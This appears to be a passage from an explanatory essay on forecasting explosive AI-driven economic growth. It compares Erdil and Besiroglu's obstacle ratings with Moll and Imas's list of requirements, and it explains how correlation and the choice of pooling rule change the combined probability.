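| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Restrictions would have to last for decades in much of the world |
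| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Output could grow a great deal first |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% | The last tasks are probably not hard enough to cause a long delay |
| AI is too hard to control | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Agencies would have to make large errors and fail to correct them |
| Research becomes too difficult | 1–10% | Cheap AI workers could be enough without it |
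| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | The preference would have to cover too much of the economy |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% | The economy is still very far from it |

The control objection is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A company might not trust a system to run a factory even if it performs very well in tests. It might pay people to check all of the system's output because the system sometimes invents facts. Developers who feared losing control of AI might also deliberately make it less independent and leave the important decisions to people. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could block explosive growth if people kept about a quarter of all tasks and σ was about 1/3. They consider both figures pessimistic but say alignment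 problems make the share of tasks less implausible.

They let models outweigh past experience in two of their ratings, but don't say exactly how much weight each received. They started with a 40% chance of a new bottleneck, based on the history of growth, then lowered it to "unlikely" because current returns to investment look comfortably high enough for growth to accelerate, and because a rush to add AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if a bottleneck came later. They also consider the record of earlier technologies a sound argument in general, but think it adds nothing once someone has answered the specific objections.

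Erdil and Besiroglu give no formula for combining their nine ratings into an overall verdict. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be 57% with every rating at the bottom of its range, 24% in the middle and 9% at the top. If the objections were fully correlated, only the most serious one would matter, and the chance would be 67–90%. Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth by 2100 "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33–66%, given AI that can do nearly all work.

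Their verdict is higher than the middle estimate for independent objections because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. One reason is the elasticity of substitution, σ. People might keep a quarter of all tasks because the law requires it, because AI is unreliable or because customers prefer human service. The formula for a one-time gain gives the same result in all three cases. With unlimited AI labour on the other tasks, output rises about 100-fold if σ is 0.7, but only about 6-fold if σ is 0.2. All three objections therefore become weaker as σ rises.

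The general usefulness of intelligence could have a similar effect. If large numbers of AI workers are good at solving problems, they may find ways around shortages of both land and machinery. If they are less useful than the models assume, investors will have less reason to pay for automation, and governments will give up less by restricting it.

However, some objections may be more likely to hold when others fail. Very rapid progress would make slow automation less likely, but it could also alarm voters into demanding restrictions, and it would leave less time to build power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss only the links that make objections hold or fail together. A forecaster who expects a strong public reaction to rapid automation should put the odds of explosive growth somewhat lower than they do.

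### Listing obstacles or listing requirements

Erdil and Besiroglu start from models in which growth explodes and ask what could stop it. Moll and Imas start from ordinary growth and list five assumptions that would all have to hold for growth to reach double digits. The two approaches are logically equivalent, because "regulation will block it" and "regulation will allow it" describe the same uncertainty, but in practice they can lead to very different estimates.

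| List | If the items are independent | If they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Nine obstacles, each with a 15% chance of blocking growth | 23% | 85% |
| Five requirements, each with a 60% chance of holding | 8% | 60% |

The figures in the table are the resulting chances of explosive growth. Someone who gives an obstacle a 15% chance should give the matching requirement an 85% chance. But a forecaster may feel that 60% is generous when asked "Will regulators allow it?" and that 15% is a serious concession when asked "Will regulators stop it?" If a forecaster gave each of the nine objections a 60% chance of failing, and treated them as independent, the chance of explosive growth would be only 1%.

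The length of the list matters too. A forecaster might give regulation a 15% chance of blocking explosive growth, then split it into limits on training, licensing rules and copyright law and give each of those 15%. If the forecaster treats the three as independent, the chance that at least one blocks explosive growth rises to 39%, although nothing about the world has changed.

Listing alternative routes to explosive growth can raise its estimated probability. Suppose accelerating research, cheap AI workers and a large one-time gain each have a 40% chance of being enough. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 78%. If the same fact decides all three, such as how cheaply AI can do physical work, the chance is still 40%.

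A better method is to estimate each item on the assumption that the earlier ones have already gone well. Erdil and Besiroglu give the formula in a footnote. With nine obstacles, the chance that none of them blocks growth is

P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 failed) × ... × P(9 fails, given that 1 to 8 failed)

where "fails" means that the obstacle doesn't block growth. If the first obstacle has an 85% chance of failing, and each later one has a 93% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 48%. That is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's verdict. Moll and Imas's list can be handled in the same way. If the first assumption has a 60% chance and the others have chances of 80%, 85%, 90% and 90% once the earlier ones hold, the result is 33%, compared with 8% for five independent assumptions at 60%.

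These conditional estimates are still guesses. But to make them, a forecaster has to say whether, for example, research would still be hard to automate once an economy had automated most of its work.

### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a growth model gives explosive growth a 50% chance, while comparison with past technologies gives it 2.5%. The plain average is 26%.

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 2.5% is 1 to 39. The combined odds are

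√(1 × 1/39) ≈ 0.16

which is a probability of 0.16/1.16, or 14%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The plain average is exactly right if exactly one of the two views is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one. The true figure is then equally likely to be 50% or 2.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule with the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell which to trust. The plain average is 5.5%, and the geometric rule gives 3.2%.

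The geometric rule works better when both forecasters have weighed evidence about the same question and each has judged its strength imperfectly. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes it as averaging the forecasters' evidence and reports that it has performed very well on real data. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), it is exact if both forecasts repeat the same evidence, or if they come from samples of equal size and the aim is to average the samples. It can also undo overconfidence, as when two forecasters have independent evidence but both double the logarithm of their odds.

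The rules differ most when one forecast is extreme. In the table, the inside view stays at 50%.

| Outside view | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 2.5% | 26% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 3% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 1% |

The geometric rule gives very low probabilities a lot of influence, which is sensible if they reflect real knowledge. But a statistical forecast that assumes a constant growth rate assigns almost no probability to 30% growth, and under the geometric rule that assumption would determine the answer. The plain average can give low probabilities too little influence. With equal weights, it can't fall below 25% here, however good the evidence for the low figure.

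The estimate also depends on how much weight each view gets. If the inside view gets three quarters of the weight, the plain average rises from 26% to 38% and the geometric result from 14% to 29%. There is no track record for explosive growth from which to calculate the right weights. The tests that favour the geometric rule also come largely from tournaments, so they have the same limits as the evidence for base rates.

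Both rules can mislead if one forecast already takes the other into account. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds already allow for the record of past technologies and for general doubts about extending models beyond their data. Averaging their figure with an outside view of 2.5% would count those doubts twice. It would be better to start from the 2.5% and adjust it for the strength of the models' evidence. If their results are ten times as likely to appear in a world where growth will explode as in one where it won't, the odds rise from 1:39 to 10:39, or a probability of about 20%.

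For forecasts of explosive growth, the plain average seems right for combining rival models when only one can be correct, such as one in which AI becomes a new kind of labour and one in which it spreads like electricity. The geometric rule seems better for combining the opinions of well-informed people who have considered both models. The choice can matter in practice because, at odds of 4 to 1, someone who cared only about the money would bet on explosive growth if its probability were 26% and against it if it were 14%.

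### How to judge a disagreement

Before averaging two forecasts, it is worth checking that they conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu's dispute with Moll and Imas is a useful example.

1. Fix the threshold and the date. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss 30% growth in the world economy by 2100. Moll and Imas discuss growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years, mainly in advanced economies. Both pairs could be right.
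2. Separate the conditional claim from the dated one. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds assume AI that can do nearly all work. Each side should therefore say how likely such AI is by the chosen date, and how likely explosive growth would be if it arrived.
3. Name the parameter in dispute. It might be the speed of adoption, the cost of a robot that can do physical work or the value of σ. Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether governments have ever blocked an innovation for decades when it could have increased output tenfold.
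4. Ask which observation each side would expect first. People who expect explosive growth might predict that firms run mostly by AI workers will double their output several years in a row. Sceptics might predict that nearly every firm will use AI while output per worker barely changes.

The last step requires an observation that one side considers more likely than the other does. Suppose the fast-growth side gives a 60% chance that investment will exceed 30% of American output by 2035, and the sceptics give it 10%. Someone who thinks the fast-growth side has a 14% chance of being right should raise that estimate to 49% if investment passes that level by then, and lower it to 7% if it doesn't.

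The test should also be something that others can measure. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster, so reports from enthusiastic users would be poor evidence.

Even good measurements may not settle the dispute over deployment for some time, because of the productivity J-curve. People who cite the J-curve can make their forecast testable by saying in advance how many years of weak productivity growth would change their minds.
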